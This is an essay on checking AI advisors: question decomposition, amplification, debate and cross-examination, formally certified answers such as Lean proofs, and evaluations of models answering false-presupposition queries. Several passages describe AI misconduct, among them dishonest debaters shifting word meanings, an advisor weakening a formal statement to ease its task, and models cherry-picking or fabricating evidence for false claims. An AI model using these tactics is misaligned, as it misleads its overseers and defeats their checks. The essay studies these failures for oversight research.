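Suppose the pharmacologist asks which of her three compounds cures the disease. She knows that A and B could work only by blocking an enzyme, and C only by opening an ion channel. She can therefore ask whether the compound that cures the disease blocks the enzyme or opens the channel. If exactly one compound cures it, this subquestion has a true answer. "It blocks the enzyme" leaves A and B, and "it opens the channel" leaves only C. Both conditions hold, and a blood test might settle the subquestion.

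A series of good steps can still end in a subquestion that doesn't help answer the original question. Someone might replace "Does A cure?" with "Does A cure and dissolve in water, cure without dissolving, or not cure?" Any answer to the new question settles the old one. The next subquestion is "Does A dissolve in water?", which also meets the conditions, because "yes" rules out that A cures without dissolving and "no" rules out that it cures and dissolves. But knowing whether A dissolves doesn't help the pharmacologist determine whether it cures. Wiśniewski counts it as a virtue of his definition that "Does A cure?" does not imply "Does A dissolve?", even though each step was valid.

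The chain cannot break in this way if, given the premises, every answer to each subquestion settles the question before it. This is a demanding condition, because answering such a subquestion takes at least as much information as answering the question it replaces, so the subquestion helps only if its answer is easier to check. If the condition isn't met, someone has to compare the final answers with the original question, not just with the step before them.

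A subquestion can also bring in a false presupposition. "Did A pass or fail last year's trial?" follows from "Does A cure?" if a trial took place and A passed it if and only if it cures. If there was no trial, the pharmacologist has replaced a sound question with an unsound one. Condition 1 fails without the premise about the trial, so anyone who applies the definition carefully has to write that premise down, and the pharmacologist can then check it separately.

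Premises can be missing as well as false. If the pharmacologist wants one compound that works, "Does A cure?" follows from her question only on the premise that at least one of the three compounds works. Without that premise, she could rule out all three and still have no answer.

Wiśniewski also proves that, when the premises are true, the subquestion is sound exactly when the original question is. If a checker finds a subquestion with no true answer, then either the original question was unsound or one of the premises is false. Splitting can therefore expose a defect that nobody noticed in the original question, but it cannot repair one. For example, if the premises are true, any question implied by "How much phlogiston is in this metal?" is also unsound.

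### Answering with the help of copies

Amplification, which evhub wanted to combine with a counterfactual oracle, gives a person several copies of the AI system she is training. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, describe a training process whose parts run side by side:

- The person receives a question, writes a subquestion and passes it to a copy of the system. She reads the reply, writes another subquestion, and after a fixed number of these answers the original question.
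- A second model learns to imitate how she splits questions and combines replies, so that it can stand in for her in most of the training.
- The system learns to produce directly the answers that the person or her stand-in reached with the copies' help.

At first the copies reply at random, and the person can answer only what she could have answered alone. The system learns to give those simple answers. She can then rely on it for simple subquestions and answer slightly harder questions, which the system learns to answer in turn. Suppose she always asks three subquestions and each further round of training adds one level. After five further rounds, the system approximates a team of 364 people, with one at the top, three below her, and so on down to 243 at the bottom. If the question concerns a hundred-page document, each member of the team can work from a small part of it.

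The way the person splits questions and combines replies gives the system its standard of a good answer, but it also introduces her mistakes. If she asks a copy whether A passed last year's trial without telling it that she wants to know whether A cures, a literal "no" could pass up the tree as evidence against A. To prevent this, she would need copies that correct her subquestions, or a habit of checking her premises before she asks.

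The finished system does not have to work by splitting questions. Christiano and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because solving the parts separately can be much less efficient than considering a problem as a whole. But someone who consults the finished system gets an answer without steps to inspect, so she has to trust that the training carried over to her question. The method also depends on people being able to split hard questions well, which the 2018 experiments did not test because a hand-written program did the splitting.

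### Following one path through the tree

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both see the question and give their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to expose the other's errors.

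"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing where to go on holiday. One debater says Alaska, and the other says Bali, which is warmer. The first replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have decided too early, either before she thought of the passport or before she knew about the faster service. The debate ends when a debater no longer expects another statement to change her mind. A debater that switches from Alaska to Hawaii halfway through loses, because it has admitted that its first answer was not the best.

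The debaters do not list every consideration. Suppose the defender claims that A cures the disease and gives three supporting claims: A reaches the diseased cells, it blocks an enzyme there, and the cells recover once the enzyme is blocked. Each of these rests on three further claims, and so on for five levels, which makes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 + 243 = 363 supporting claims. At ten minutes each, the pharmacologist would need about 40 hours to check just the 243 claims at the lowest level.

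In a debate, the other system, the challenger, picks one of the first three claims to dispute. The defender supports it with the three claims below it, the challenger picks one of those, and after five choices they reach a single claim at the bottom. The pharmacologist has read 15 supporting claims and has to check one. If exactly one of the 243 bottom claims is false and the challenger knows where it is, the challenger can choose the path that leads to it. Checking one bottom claim at random would have a 1 in 243 chance of finding it.

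How much this reduces checking depends on how well the challenger can find the error. If it chooses the right branch 90% of the time at each of five levels, it reaches the false claim in about 59% of debates (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). If it can only guess, it does no better than a random check. Some arguments are obfuscated, meaning that people know they are wrong but no one can find the faulty step.

Checking one path through the tree can be enough because, if three claims entail the one above them and that one is false, at least one of the three must be false. This reasoning depends on the entailment, so the challenger must also be free to argue that the three claims, even if true, do not entail the one above. Arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence are harder to check, because the conclusion can be wrong even when every piece is right. Irving and colleagues suggest that the debaters state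 their confidence in each piece, so that the challenger can attack any overstatement.

Debate gives some protection against false presuppositions. The debaters choose their own answers, so one of them can reply that there was no trial last year and win if the other has assumed there was one. But the judge has to be willing to believe that there was no trial. Irving and colleagues worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion fits what one already thinks. If the pharmacologist is sure that there was a trial, a debater may be more likely to win by agreeing with her.

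The proposal's central assumption is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and Irving and colleagues say that experiments must determine whether it holds in a given setting. They also want judges to reward a debater that admits ignorance, but only if it can defend the admission against its opponent, because otherwise a debater could win every debate by saying "nobody can know".

### What the complexity result shows

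Irving and colleagues support the idea with a theorem about which problems a debate can decide. A procedure runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and computer scientists count such procedures as efficient. A polynomial-time judge working alone can solve the problems in a class called P. If an advisor gives her a solution to check, she can handle the problems in the class NP. If she judges a debate between perfect players, she can decide every problem in PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps.

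The proof is short because every PSPACE problem is equivalent to a game in which two players take turns. The answer is yes if the first player can reach an ending that passes a quick check, whatever the second player replies. The debaters play the game, and the judge makes the final check.

Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are six primes below 16, but suppose the defender says there are seven. It must also say how many are below 8. If it truthfully says four, it is committed to three between 8 and 15, where there are only two, so the challenger disputes that half. The defender then says there is one between 8 and 11, which leaves two between 12 and 15. The challenger disputes the second group, and the defender puts one prime at 12 or 13 and one at 14 or 15. When the challenger disputes the last pair, the defender has to name 14 or 15 in the fourth round, and the judge sees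 that the number is not prime. She has only had to do some addition and test one number. For a count of the primes below 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion), 40 rounds would be enough.

The theorem assumes an exactly defined problem, a judge who never makes a mistake, and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. It does not show that training will produce perfect play, or that a human judge is good enough for honesty to be the winning strategy. Irving and colleagues call such results "analogies only" and don't expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE.

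They worry most about debates that use concepts the judge does not have. A judge who knows no category theory can still see that if forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, and the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, then the free functor is unique. A chemist who believes in phlogiston can check the claim that a metal would get lighter if burning released something from it, then weigh the metal and see evidence against his theory without understanding oxygen. Both examples involve reasoning that a judge can follow by its form. But much expert reasoning relies on concepts that nobody can yet reduce to rules, and the theorem offers little reassurance about those.

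In theory, amplification can solve the same class of problems as debate, because a polynomially deep tree of subquestions can also settle the problems in PSPACE. In practice, debate has one clear advantage because the person does not have to think of the subquestions. A person using amplification to find the best of 1,024 holiday destinations would need ten levels of pairwise comparisons. In a debate, one system names a destination, and the other wins if it can name a better one.

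### Holding a debater to one meaning

In trial debates on physics puzzles, dishonest debaters often avoided being caught by shifting the meaning of their words. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe the problem and a remedy in *Writeup* (2020). In one puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and displaces more water, so the tub overflows.

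"The iceberg" can mean the ice alone or the ice together with its air. The ice alone displaces more water after the air escapes, but that does not make the tub overflow, because the air no longer displaces any. If the ice and air together displaced more water, the tub would overflow, but they do not. The argument therefore fails under either meaning. The defender says it meant the ice when the challenger disputes that the displacement increases, and the ice and air when the challenger disputes the overflow. The judge looks mainly at the last small dispute, where the defender always seems to be right.

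The rules limited an argument to 250 characters, which left an honest debater little room to explain the trick. A judge could not simply punish vagueness, because the limit made honest debaters vague too.

Barnes and colleagues therefore let each debater cross-examine copies of the other. The challenger asks a copy of the defender, taken just after it made the claim, whether "the iceberg" includes the air. The copy does not know which part of the argument the challenger will attack, so it cannot pick the convenient meaning. If the copies consistently say "only the ice", the challenger disputes the overflow. If they say "ice and air", it disputes the increase. If they contradict each other, the challenger shows the judge both replies.

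"Does the iceberg displace more water?" has two readings, each with its own pair of direct answers, and cross-examination settles which reading is meant before the argument starts. It would work equally well on a debater that called B "the stronger drug" because of its larger maximum effect, then relied on a different sense of "stronger" to conclude that patients need less of it.

Cross-examination also enlarges the class of problems that a debate can decide in theory, from PSPACE to NEXP. NEXP includes problems whose solutions are exponentially long. Such a solution is too long to fit in the debate, but the challenger can ask copies about any small part of it and check that their replies agree.

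However, cross-examination settles only what the debaters mean. Barnes and colleagues define the meaning of a debater's question as the explanation the debater would have given when writing it. In the discussion below the post, a member of the team was less sure how to define the meaning of the question that starts the debate. The team had already met this difficulty while constructing dishonest arguments for some puzzles, when they noticed that the puzzle was underspecified and that a different answer was quite reasonable. If the pharmacologist asks which policy is best, cross-examination can reveal each debater's standard for "best", but she still has to choose a standard.

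Barnes and colleagues also doubt that the scheme is stable in training. A dishonest debater has to give the same answers as its own copies while staying unpredictable to an opponent that is also a copy of it. The researchers suspect this game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own.

### Checking one step of a long piece of work

The 2018 theorem lets the honest debater compute for an exponentially long time, which no real system can do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to win with a polynomial amount of work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The debate is called "doubly efficient" because the judge must also do far less work than either debater.

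The case for splitting a question into parts treats human judgement, such as whether a study has a serious flaw, as a black box that anyone can consult but nobody can replace with a formula. This matters because the best-known methods for checking a single powerful system rely on an exact mathematical description of the problem, and their main theorems become false once the calculation can consult a black box. Setting two systems against each other avoids this problem.

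If people always give the same judgement on the same question, cross-examination makes the procedure simple. The defender writes out every step of its work, the challenger names one step as wrong, and the judge checks only that step, using at most one human judgement. If the defender's conclusion is wrong, some step must be wrong, and an honest challenger can find it by redoing the work.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, count how much of such a debate the judge has to read. For a calculation with 1,048,576 elementary operations, 23 bits are enough. Twenty identify the operation the challenger disputes, and three give its result and two inputs. The number grows with the logarithm of the calculation's length, so doubling the length adds one bit. Their result again assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

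Human judgements vary, however. Asked whether a study is flawed, perhaps three raters in four will say yes. Uncertain steps also give a dishonest defender an opening, which Irving and colleagues had noticed in 2018. It could choose an outcome at each step that is plausible by itself but that leads, over many steps, to a very unlikely conclusion. The 2023 protocol prevents this by making the two debaters draw the outcomes jointly:

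1. The defender states the probability that people would answer yes at this step, say 0.75.
2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1 through a separate copy, so that neither can adjust its number to the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part. For example, 0.7 and 0.6 give 0.3.
3. If the result is at most 0.75, the step counts as a yes. Otherwise it counts as a no.
4. The challenger can stop the debate if it thinks that 0.75 was wrong. The judge then puts this one question to people many times. The defender wins if the share of yeses is close enough to 0.75, and the challenger wins if it is not.
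5. If the challenger never stops the debate, the defender's final answer stands.

Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. The defender searches for studies, excludes the flawed ones and runs the statistics, explaining each decision. If the challenger objects to the exclusion of one study, raters look only at that study. After training, the defender and challenger still debate each question someone asks, but without human raters. People trust the defender's answer as long as the challenger raises no objection.

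The protocol needs one more condition. A defender could misstate every probability by an amount too small for the raters to detect, and the small errors could add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the result not depend too strongly on small differences in human judgement. For some number K, the following must hold:

change in the probability of the final answer < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

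Suppose a contract has 100 passages and is acceptable only if a rater approves every one. The contract passes 90.5% of the time if each passage has a 99.9% chance of approval, but only 81.9% of the time if each has a 99.8% chance. A change of 0.1 percentage points in each judgement changes the result by 8.6 points, so K must be more than 86. If the final answer depended on the average of the 100 judgements, the same change would move it by only 0.1 points, and K could be close to 1.

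The number of human judgements grows with the square of K, so the method saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps. It wouldn't save work on a contract that needs every passage approved, although drafting contracts is one of the examples that motivated the research. Asking several raters about each passage and taking the majority would lower K if the raters are usually right. Even for K = 1, the constants in the proof require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. The proof uses these constants to show that the number of ratings stays fixed however long the work is, and a protocol designed for practical use could probably use far fewer.

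The theorems also cover a defender that devises its own plan and argues for it, but only if people could have verified the whole argument given enough time. An advisor may reach conclusions for which no such argument of manageable length exists. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that case open, along with the case where judges are wrong about some questions rather than merely uncertain. At each step, the defender wins by predicting what people would say, as a human simulator does, so the method is safe only if people are right about the small questions.

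### When one advisor might be enough

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, question the need for a second system. Debate assumes that the two systems are equally able and that one of them is truthful, and they doubt that developers can count on either assumption. A checker cannot always verify a single advisor's answer with little work, because if any one of the advisor's judgements could reverse the result, the checker would have to repeat them all. Chen, Kalai and Xi prove that a little work is enough when the result is robust, meaning that it stays the same even if a small share of the judgements is wrong.

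The checker can then rely on random samples. Suppose the advisor's conclusion rests on 10,000 judgements and would still hold if up to 5% of them were wrong. Errors could change the conclusion only if they affected more than 5% of the judgements, in which case checking 60 at random would catch at least one error about 95% of the time. The full method is more complicated, because the advisor must also commit to its record in advance and prove that each judgement concerned the right question.

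Chen and colleagues argue that conclusions based on human judgement should be robust to errors anyway, since people make mistakes. That seems right for the caffeine review, where a few misjudged studies should not change the finding. Their argument is less convincing for the contract, where a single error can matter. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention companies and governments that have lost millions because of a misplaced comma. If 1% of passages are bad, 60 random checks would find none of them more than half the time, while a challenger that knows the location of a bad passage needs only one check.

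## The case for asking only for answers that can be checked independently

Some answers come with a certificate, which lets a weaker party check the answer without trusting its source. This check doesn't require a second system that can find the error, as debate does, or a conclusion that holds despite a few mistakes, as random sampling does. If people ask an advisor only questions whose answers come with certificates, a bad answer fails the check whether the advisor is honest, approval-seeking or hostile.

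Sarma and Hay (2017) discussed this idea for AI safety in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* and recommended starting with mathematics. They regarded computer algebra systems, which solve equations and compute integrals, as primitive oracles, and wanted researchers to connect them to theorem provers, programs that check each step of a proof. They worried, among other things, that a larger AI system could exploit flaws in such an oracle, giving hard-to-verify answers to carry out plans its users know nothing about.

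### Finding an answer and checking it

Suppose someone wants to know which two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8,051. Working alone, they could try the prime numbers in order and would succeed at the 23rd, which is 83, but if an advisor answers "83 × 97", they can confirm it with one multiplication. For the product of two 300-digit primes, trying primes in order would never finish in practice, but a computer could check the advisor's answer by multiplying the two factors in far less than a second.

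Multiplying 83 by 97 is enough of a check if the asker wants one example of a factor. If she wants the complete list of prime factors, she also has to check that 83 and 97 are prime, because otherwise at least one of them could be factored further.

Negative answers are usually harder to certify. The number 8,053 is prime, so an advisor has no factor to show. Mathematicians have devised short certificates for primes, but checking these takes more understanding than checking a multiplication. Similarly, an advisor can point to a bug in a program, but it needs a proof or an exhaustive search to show that there are no bugs. If people accept only certified replies, an advisor may have nothing to give them when the true answer is "none of them".

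The most general certificate in mathematics is a formal proof, which a computer can check down to the basic rules of logic. Until recently, writing one took a great deal of work. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) reports that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture on packing spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the theorem prover most popular with mathematicians.

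### Seventeen million lines that nobody has to read

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which mathematicians use to study how the prime numbers are distributed. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that every other zero has real part ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof in Lean he had made with Claude, the company's AI.

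The question already existed in exact form. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described a formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, more than a year earlier. So nobody could have adjusted the statement to suit the proof. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the result on four grounds:

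1. **The statement is right.** Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted Mathlib's version.
2. **The code compiles.** Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. **The code proves that statement.** Volunteers put the hypothesis in a separate file that relied only on Mathlib, and two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.
4. **The proof is valid.** Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it.

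Only the first of these required anyone to understand the Riemann hypothesis. For the mechanical part, Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 modules compiled without errors and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check matters because a file that declared the Riemann hypothesis to be an axiom would also compile. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, another Anthropic product, but anyone who distrusted it could run the same checkers without it.

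The checkers themselves could be faulty. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, mentions that Lean has had a soundness bug, a flaw that could let it accept an invalid proof. A clever enough advisor might look for another. The communities therefore used two checkers that have been formally proved, relative to set theory, to be unable to accept a false proof.

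Compiling an advisor's code also means running it. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to examine its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he put the code in a sandbox first, because it could in theory have deleted his files. For the Riemann proof, the checkers worked on an export that could not run anything. A proof's size can also be an obstacle. When Xena's author tried to check the Fermat proof, his computer ran out of memory, and he could say nothing about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

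### Where the elliptic-curve seeds came from

A certificate doesn't have to be a proof. Many digital signatures rely on elliptic curves that NIST, the US standards agency, adopted in 2000. Each curve depends on a number called a seed. According to Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), the National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without explaining them. Some people suspected that the NSA had tried many seeds and kept ones that produced curves it could break.

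The best-known story was that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had made the seeds by hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* reported this as a rumour but offered the money for cracking "these five hashes". Nobody can work backwards from a hash to the original text, so searchers tried joke after joke, and found nothing. Their question, "Which sentence produces this seed?", was unsound, because no sentence did. They could not learn this from a failed search, since they might not have tried the right joke yet.

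Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude without mentioning the passphrase theory. The model solved it in under half an hour. We can't tell from one case how much the wording mattered, but the question as worded this time had a true answer.

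*What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how the model found where the seeds came from. It guessed that the original software had used one of the ordinary random number generators of the 1990s. It then found that in some seeds the top bit of every 32-bit block was zero, which would happen by chance about once in 5,810 times. Such a generator can be run backwards as easily as forwards, so the model traced the seeds back to their starting values, which were clock times.

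The answer is easy to check. For the widely used curve P-256, if the generator starts at 871,696,354 (a time on 16 August 1997, in seconds since 1970), the 1,842nd 20-byte batch of its output is the published seed. Valsorda (2026) wrote his own version of the program to verify the claim (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*).

A coincidental match is practically impossible. Two years contain about 63 million seconds, and allowing any of the first 16 usable batches for each second gives about a billion possibilities, or 2³⁰. A seed has 160 bits, so the chance that one of these possibilities would match it by luck is about 1 in 2¹³⁰.

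Rerunning the program shows where the seeds came from, but it cannot rule out that the NSA chose selectively among them. About half of the usable seeds that the generator produced never became published curves, and nobody knows why. For P-256, batch 876 would have worked as well. Valsorda rules out the best-known suspicion with a separate argument. Choosing among a billion possibilities gives barely 30 bits of freedom, and the method that critics had described for planting a weak curve used 70. This argument is short and convincing, but a person has to follow it because no program can check it.

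### What came with OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Only some of the answers in OpenAI's October 2026 release had certificates. The company gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). It then posted 722 manuscripts on 372 of those problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three within 24 hours because of errors.

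Xena notes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, and that the three withdrawn papers, which shared a sign error, had none. If a paper has no code, a mathematician has to read the argument line by line. If the code states and proves the paper's main theorem, she can concentrate on the statement and let a computer check the proof. It also doesn't matter how many of the 4,000 problems the model failed to solve, because those failures don't affect whether a given proof is valid.

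However, she can't assume that the code proves what the paper claims. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code did not even state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960. The main theorem in its code is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, which Xena calls an impressive achievement in its own right. OpenAI had never said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who saw "comes with Lean code" could easily conclude that a computer had checked it, much as the pharmacologist might read "A" as a complete list.

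### A valid proof of the wrong statement

A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone still has to confirm that the statement expresses the question people meant to ask. Lean's reference manual warns that a successful check is meaningful only if the formal statement matches its intended meaning.

Xena's author illustrates the danger with a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. His version looks right but lets a, b and c be any natural number, and in Lean the natural numbers include 0. Other slips would have other effects:

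| Formal version | Status | What a checker would accept |
|---|---|---|
| a, b and c may be 0 | False | A one-line disproof: 0³ + 0³ = 0³ |
| a, b and c positive, n at least 3 | Fermat's Last Theorem | A very long proof |
| The same, but only when n is a multiple of 4 | True but much weaker | A short proof known since Fermat's time |
| The same, but n is both at least 3 and less than 3 | True of nothing | A one-line proof |

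An advisor asked to settle the version in the first row could truthfully report that the statement is false and supply a certificate. A mathematician would spot the problem immediately because the counterexample is so silly. The version in the last row is worse. It is true only because no number is both at least 3 and less than 3, just as "no compound failed last year's trial" is true if there was no trial. A proof checker would still accept a proof of that version.

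A completed proof therefore protects against mistakes that make a statement false, but not against mistakes that make it weak or empty. Besides the main hypothesis, the Riemann release proves three statements about related functions, called Dirichlet L-functions, in wording that does not come from Mathlib. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* examines these statements clause by clause and finds that two of them depend on a strict inequality. With "at least 0" in place of "greater than 0", they would be false, because some zeros lie exactly on the boundary. Nobody could then have proved them, so the mistake would have been discovered. But an extra condition that excluded too many zeros would have made the statements easier to prove, and only a careful reader would have noticed it.

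The same reasoning helps with a case that Xena presents as harder. An AI system built by the company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem that lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. To understand the statement, a reader needs about 5,600 lines of definitions from a library that an AI also wrote. Xena reports no encounter with anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional entries on the list. It treats the system's success in proving the theorem as the best evidence that those definitions are right.

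If the advisor's proof of the classification of finite simple groups passes the check, that is good evidence against one kind of error in its definitions. If a definition described the wrong group, a simple group would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and no proof would pass. But if a definition were so loose that almost any group satisfied it, the theorem would be easier to prove, and the proof could still pass. The advisor has in effect written both the question and the answer here, whereas people published the Riemann hypothesis before anyone proved it.

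A simple precaution is for people to write the formal question first and keep it where the advisor cannot change it. Rute (2025) describes a proposal from a discussion among Lean users to give each open problem its own file, so that anyone could see at once if a claimed solution had altered the statement. He thought this mainly useful against cranks, but it would work equally well against an advisor that quietly makes its task easier.

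The precaution relies on trustworthy definitions, and people can write those only so fast. More than 700 contributors have worked on Mathlib, which has over 100,000 definitions. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026), several of the mathematicians who build such libraries, are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as quickly as possible, and expect that doing it badly would cause lasting damage. Their concern seems justified, because any later question that uses a faulty definition will be faulty too.

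### Asking related questions and comparing the answers

When an answer has no certificate, people can still test it by asking the advisor several logically related questions and checking whether the answers can all be true. The pharmacologist can do this without understanding the disease.

Suppose the advisor gives these probabilities when she asks about two of her compounds in separate conversations:

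- A cures the disease: 60%
- B cures the disease: 50%
- A and B both cure it: 5%

The chance that at least one of them works is 60% plus 50%, minus the 5% chance that both work, because adding the first two figures counts those cases twice. That gives 105%, which is impossible. If the first two figures are right, the chance that both work must be at least 10%.

She now knows that something is wrong, but not which figure is wrong or whether the mistake is large. The total is 5 points too high and three figures contribute to it, so she can deduce only that at least one of them is off by about 1.7 points or more.

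If the third figure were 30%, the total would be 80% and the three answers would fit together, but they could still be badly wrong. An advisor that had confused the two compounds and swapped their names throughout would report 50% for A, 60% for B and 30% for both, which fit together just as well. Comparing its answers about A and B with each other would not expose the confusion, because the swap preserves every logical relation between them. She would need an outside fact, such as a laboratory result for A.

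An advisor's answers can also be consistent but false. A human simulator would be about as consistent as the people it imitates, and people can give a fairly coherent account of something false, as eighteenth-century chemists did with phlogiston. A deceptive advisor that saw all the questions together could make its answers agree. Putting the questions to separate copies of the advisor makes this harder, but copies that share a false belief will still agree with each other.

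Even a contradiction between two answers proves an error only if the words mean the same thing in both questions. An advisor that calls drug A stronger than drug B, and later calls B stronger than A, may have compared doses the first time and maximum effects the second. In that case, the contradiction reveals an ambiguity in the question, which is also useful to know.

Related questions can expose a false presupposition too. If the pharmacologist asks which of her three compounds passed last year's trial and which failed, and the advisor answers "none" to both questions, the answers contradict her belief that all three took part. An advisor that seeks approval would not give her this clue.

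### Most advice has no certificate

The obvious objection to asking only for certified answers is that people mostly want answers that can't be certified. If an advisor says "A cures the disease", it can't attach anything that would let a pharmacologist confirm the claim at her desk. She can run a trial, which tests the claim without relying on the advisor's word, but that takes years and may harm patients if the advisor was wrong. There may be no decisive test of an answer to "Which policy is best?", even after someone has chosen a standard for "best".

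*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Part of the reason may be that developers can train a system on answers that a program marks right or wrong. If so, the chasm strengthens the arguments both for and against asking only for answers that can be checked independently. People who do this use AI where it is most capable, but they give up its help with open-ended questions, where its mistakes are more likely and harder to see.

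Narrowing a question can sometimes make its answer checkable. No certificate can show that an infusion pump is safe, but a formal proof could show whether the pump's program can ever order more than 5 millilitres an hour, whatever buttons a nurse presses. Sarma and Hay point out that engineers already use theorem provers mainly for software and hardware where errors would have serious consequences. The proof would not show that 5 millilitres an hour is a safe limit for a child, or that the motor obeys the program. A pharmacologist and an engineer know how to investigate those questions, but neither could have ruled out every bug by reading the program.

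Asking only for checkable answers helps much less with the three compounds. The pharmacologist could ask for a proof that the advisor had done its statistics correctly, or for a laboratory test that compound A should pass if it works as the advisor says. Either would catch some errors. But a correct calculation can start from bad data, and a compound can pass every laboratory test and then fail in patients.

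The policy is therefore too strict as a rule for every question, because it would forbid her to ask about cures at all. It makes more sense as a preference. When two questions would serve her equally well and only one has an answer she can check, she should ask that one. It also makes sense as a firm rule where the advisor may be hostile and a wrong answer would be disastrous, since losing some good advice is then acceptable. For everything else, she needs either a check that works without certificates, such as debate, or a good reason to trust the advisor.

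## Do current models correct questions that rest on false assumptions?

Before the pharmacologist can check or trust an answer, her question has to have one. The approaches described so far differ on who must ensure that it does. Oracle designs and the two honesty programmes mostly rely on the asker to supply a sound question, whereas in a debate, a debater may reply that there was no trial. Falbo's case for asking before you know that there is an answer also depends on someone correcting you. If advisors reliably correct unsound questions, the pharmacologist can ask freely; otherwise, she has to establish her presuppositions some other way.

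### Firmer assumptions meet less resistance

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned each of about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge into five queries, each assuming the claim more firmly than the last. If the claim were that compound A cures the disease, the first query would ask whether it does, the second would suggest that it does, and the third would ask about the evidence that it does. The fourth would request an article supporting the claim, and the fifth would demand one.

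A December 2025 test covered six models: GPT-OSS 20B, GPT-5 Mini, Qwen 3 8B, Qwen 3 32B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each ran either with and without extended reasoning or at a higher and a lower level of it. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. Even with it, the models left between 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of the false claims unchallenged, counting neutral replies as failures. For the most forceful queries, the range was 37% to 70%.

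Those last figures probably mix two faults, because a model told to write an article defending a false claim may be following instructions rather than falling for the claim. The article misleads its reader either way. Sathyanathan and colleagues read 240 replies in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. In 43% of them the model picked out favourable evidence, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts, and in about 12% it made evidence up.

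Reasoning also made some models more sceptical of true claims. With reasoning on, Qwen 3 8B's accuracy rose from 55% to 67% on false claims but fell from 77% to 70% on true ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash improved on both, but the drop in accuracy on true claims recurs in other experiments.

### Confidence in an answer says little about the question

Developers often have a model abstain when its confidence in its answer is low. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether low confidence also indicates that a question rests on a false assumption. He used five small models (Gemma 2 2B, Qwen2.5 3B, 7B and 14B, and Llama-3.1-8B) and took 500 questions with false assumptions and 500 without from CREPE, a collection of questions posted on a Reddit forum for simple explanations.

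The detection score is the probability that a signal rates a randomly chosen question with a false presupposition as more suspect than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect detector scores 1. Answer confidence scored between 0.49 and 0.58, even after Wagner trained a classifier on it. The models answered questions with false presuppositions about as fluently as sound ones. Asking the models directly whether a question contained a false assumption worked a little better for four of them, scoring 0.64 to 0.67, but scored only 0.43 for Qwen2.5-3B, which labeled nearly every question sound.

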